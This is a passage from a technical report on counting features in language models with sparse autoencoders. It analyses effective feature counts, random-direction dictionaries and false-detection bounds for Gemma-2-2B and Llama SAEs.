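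Curved structures have a similar effect. Two coordinates completely describe a circle, such as the one formed by representations of the months, but an SAE that uses only a few latents at a time may cover it with twelve or fifty latents, each active on a short arc.

Absorption changes which latents are active. Suppose one latent stands for words that start with S and another for *snake*. The SAE can activate one latent instead of two on *snake* by adding the starts-with-S direction to the *snake* latent and leaving the general latent off. Both latents still exist, but the count of active features on *snake* is one too low, and the general latent has an unexplained exception.

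The dictionary an SAE learns also depends on its random starting weights, which Korznikov and colleagues list among the known faults of SAEs. It isn't clear whether this makes the feature count too high or too low. Suppose two runs each find 100,000 latents and have 30,000 in common. If each run found a random sample of the real features, the capture-recapture method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations would give a total of 100,000 × 100,000 / 30,000, or about 330,000. But if the latents that appear in only one run are arbitrary, there might be only 30,000 features.

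The variance that SAEs leave unexplained could come from many rare features. If 300 equally strong active latents account for 65% of the variance, and the remaining 35% comes from features of the same strength that are each active on one token in a million, there would have to be about 160 million of these rare features. The remainder could also come from a few dense or curved structures, so it doesn't set a lower limit on the number of features.

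### Giving rare latents less weight

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, replace the number of latents with an effective number that depends on how much the SAE uses each one. They add up a latent's activations over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives its share $a_i$. The effective number of features is

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i a_i\ln a_i\Big),$$

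the exponential of the entropy. If all latents have equal shares, $F$ is the number of latents. If 100 latents share 90% of the activation equally and another 9,900 share the remaining 10%, $F$ is only about 220.

To test the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy autoencoders like those of Elhage and colleagues, each with 20 features and five dimensions, then trained SAEs on their activations. The effective number of features from the SAEs correlated at 0.94 with the one calculated directly from the toy models' weights. A second test used a small network with 64 hidden neurons and varied the dictionary size from half to 16 times the number of neurons. As the dictionary grew, the effective number levelled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough but kept growing if it was weak, which they attribute to splitting.

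They also applied the measure to Pythia-70M, a language model with 512 dimensions. In one of its early layers, 21,000 latents were active at least occasionally, but the effective number of features was 5,600, or about 11 per dimension. In a figure in the same paper, the effective number peaks at about 10,000, or about 20 per dimension.

Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference. This seems wrong for features that can be active together in any combination. In the example with 10,000 latents, 220 orthogonal directions can't represent 10,000 independently varying values, even if most of the latents are rarely active. $F$ is better understood as a summary of how unevenly the SAE uses its latents.

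The count $F$ also doesn't correct for feature splitting. If every latent splits into two that are used equally often, each share halves and $F$ doubles. $F$ therefore counts duplicates as extra features, while giving little weight to rare features that may be real. Bereska and colleagues warn that the absolute numbers change with the SAE's settings and recommend comparing networks only under identical settings.

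### Dictionaries made of random directions

A more direct check is to train an SAE whose latents can't match the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues did this for Gemma-2-2B by fixing the SAE's 73,728 dictionary directions at random values and training only the rest of the SAE. This SAE is a random code, in the sense used throughout this report, with a learned readout.

With an L0 of 160, this SAE explained 58% of the variance using random directions, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. A large dictionary of random directions can approximate even vectors that have no sparse structure. For a vector in a uniformly random direction in 2,304 dimensions, the 160 directions with the largest overlaps, out of 73,728 random ones, have an average overlap of only 0.066 with it. By a rough calculation, the best combination of these 160 reproduces about 43% of the vector's squared length.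 Real activations aren't spread evenly over all dimensions, which should make them easier to approximate.

Nearly all the random directions were also in use. Only 0.5% of them were active on fewer than one token in a million, compared with 0.1% of trained latents. An SAE's use of its whole dictionary is therefore very weak evidence that the model has that many features.

Random directions did surprisingly well on other standard tests. In one, Korznikov and colleagues picked the single latent that best separates two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and trained a classifier on it. At an L0 of 225, the accuracy was 0.70 for both the random and the trained dictionary. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will fit a given concept by chance. On a test of changing one fact about a city without changing others, the random dictionary scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the trained one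 0.72 to 0.74.

A third version came closest to full training. Its directions could move during training, but had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. It explained 79% of the variance. To measure interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe 200 latents from examples and then predict from each description which texts activate the latent. The predictions were right 88% of the time for this version, compared with 90% for a fully trained SAE.

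This version is only partly random. A unit vector with an overlap of 0.8 with its starting point can still have an overlap of 0.6 with any direction orthogonal to that point. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.02, so this leaves room for a lot of learning. The fully random dictionary is a fairer baseline. Its lower explained variance is good evidence that trained latents follow real structure in the activations, but it doesn't show that each latent is a feature.

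Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data, where the true features are known. They generated activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and L0. When feature frequencies varied widely, three of four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them frequent ones. High explained variance was possible despite this low recovery because the most frequent 9% of features accounted for about 59% of all activity. The fourth SAE type recovered 43% of the features.

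This test is hard because its synthetic code is badly overloaded. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, a cut-off at 1/2 would produce about 420 false detections per input, even if all the directions were known. Sparse recovery would probably fail too, since it needs about $2k\ln(n/k) \approx 200$ dimensions. Even so, one SAE type recovered 99.9% of the directions when all features were equally frequent. A feature's direction can therefore be learned from many examples even when a threshold readout can't reliably tell whether that feature is active on any single input.

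### Testing dictionaries against the random-code bound

The random-code bound provides a test of a dictionary's size. The test assumes that every latent is a separate feature with a random direction, that L0 is the true number of active features, and that all features are independent and equally strong. Under these assumptions, one can calculate how many absent features a threshold readout would detect by mistake. If these false detections far outnumber the active features, at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

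For example, with 2,304 dimensions, an L0 of 70 and a cut-off at 1/2, a dictionary of 16,384 latents gives about 34 false detections and could be mostly readable. A dictionary of a million latents gives about 2,200, which is too many for it to be mostly readable.

The SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues allow the same calculation with published values:

| | Gemma, L0 = 80 | Gemma, L0 = 160 | Gemma, L0 = 320 | Llama, L0 = 80 | Llama, L0 = 160 | Llama, L0 = 320 |
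| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latents | 73,728 | 73,728 | 73,728 | 131,072 | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| False detections, cut-off at 1/2 | 270 | 2,100 | 6,600 | 23 | 750 | 4,800 |
| Cut-off that balances both errors | 0.71 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| False detections and misses at that cut-off, each | 5 | 46 | 177 | 0.4 | 14 | 107 |
| Features supported with 10% errors of each kind | 360,000 | 2,700 | 400 | 3.8 billion | 200,000 | 3,000 |

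(The figures use the Gaussian tail. In the last row, the readout misses a tenth of the active features, and false detections number a tenth of $k$.)

With a cut-off of 1/2, every dictionary fails except the one for Llama-3-8B at the lowest L0, which gives 23 false detections and 80 correct ones. The Gemma dictionary would need an L0 of 38 or less to keep false detections below a tenth of the active features.

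### Explaining the false detections

Part of the failure comes from the cut-off of 1/2, which is too low for such long lists. For Gemma at an L0 of 80, raising it to 0.71 reduces false detections from 270 to about five, with about five misses. An SAE can learn such a cut-off through its bias, so the dictionary is consistent with a random code at this L0. At an L0 of 320, no cut-off is accurate enough, and the one that gives equal numbers of false detections and misses fails to detect more than half of the active features.

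Better probes reduce false detections only slightly. With 32 latents per dimension, a Wiener filter removes 1/32 of the noise variance, which lowers their number from 270 to about 240.

Unequal strengths could explain much more. Suppose 40 of 160 active latents in Gemma have strength 1 and the other 120 have strength 0.2. The weak latents add little noise, so a cut-off at 1/2 produces about 12 false detections instead of 2,100. The readout finds the strong latents easily but misses nearly all the weak ones. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 to find them would produce more than 17,000 false detections. The full dictionary could still be right, since a latent that is weak on one input may be strong on another. But L0 would be four times the number of features the next layer can read at once.

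L0 may also count features that are absent. If 51 of 73,728 independent features were active in Gemma, a readout with a cut-off at 1/2 would also count about 29 absent ones as active, giving an L0 of about 80 when the true $k$ is 51.

Correlation between latents can help in a more limited way. Costa and Tolooshams derive why their most constrained SAE, with no bias and the same directions for reading and reconstructing, moved latents apart if they were often active together. For a set $S$ of active latents, let $W_S$ contain their directions and $z_S$ their strengths. If the strengths are the best possible fit, the part of the activation that they leave unexplained is orthogonal to all the active directions. The encoder's reading is then $W_S^\top W_S z_S$, and for it to equal $z_S$,

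$$(W_S^\top W_S-I)\,z_S=0.$$

If the same latents occur together in enough different proportions, this is possible only if their directions are orthogonal. A bias, longer encoder vectors or separate encoder directions can meet the same requirement without full orthogonality.

However, this condition covers only the active latents, and false detections occur on absent ones. Templeton and colleagues found that latents with similar directions in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries tend to have related meanings. False detections of latents related to the active ones are therefore probably more common than in a random code.

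The remaining explanation is that many latents aren't separate features. This is possible, since the random dictionary has the same $d$, $n$ and L0 as a trained dictionary even though its directions are unrelated to the model's features. But splitting alone would still leave too many false detections for Gemma. If every feature had split into ten latents, the 7,400 underlying features would still produce about 210 false detections at an L0 of 160. Halving $k$ helps more than reducing $n$ tenfold. It reduces the false detections eightfold at the same cut-off, and leaves only about five with a better cut-off.

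L0 is therefore the less reliable of the two numbers. Gemma-2-2B has the same features whether a researcher sets L0 to 80 or to 320. The higher setting only uses more latents to describe the same activations, and many of those latents are probably weak or redundant. So the number of features active at once is uncertain by at least a factor of four, even though the model's weights and width are public. As L0 rises from 80 to 320, the random-code estimate for Gemma falls from 360,000 features to 400.
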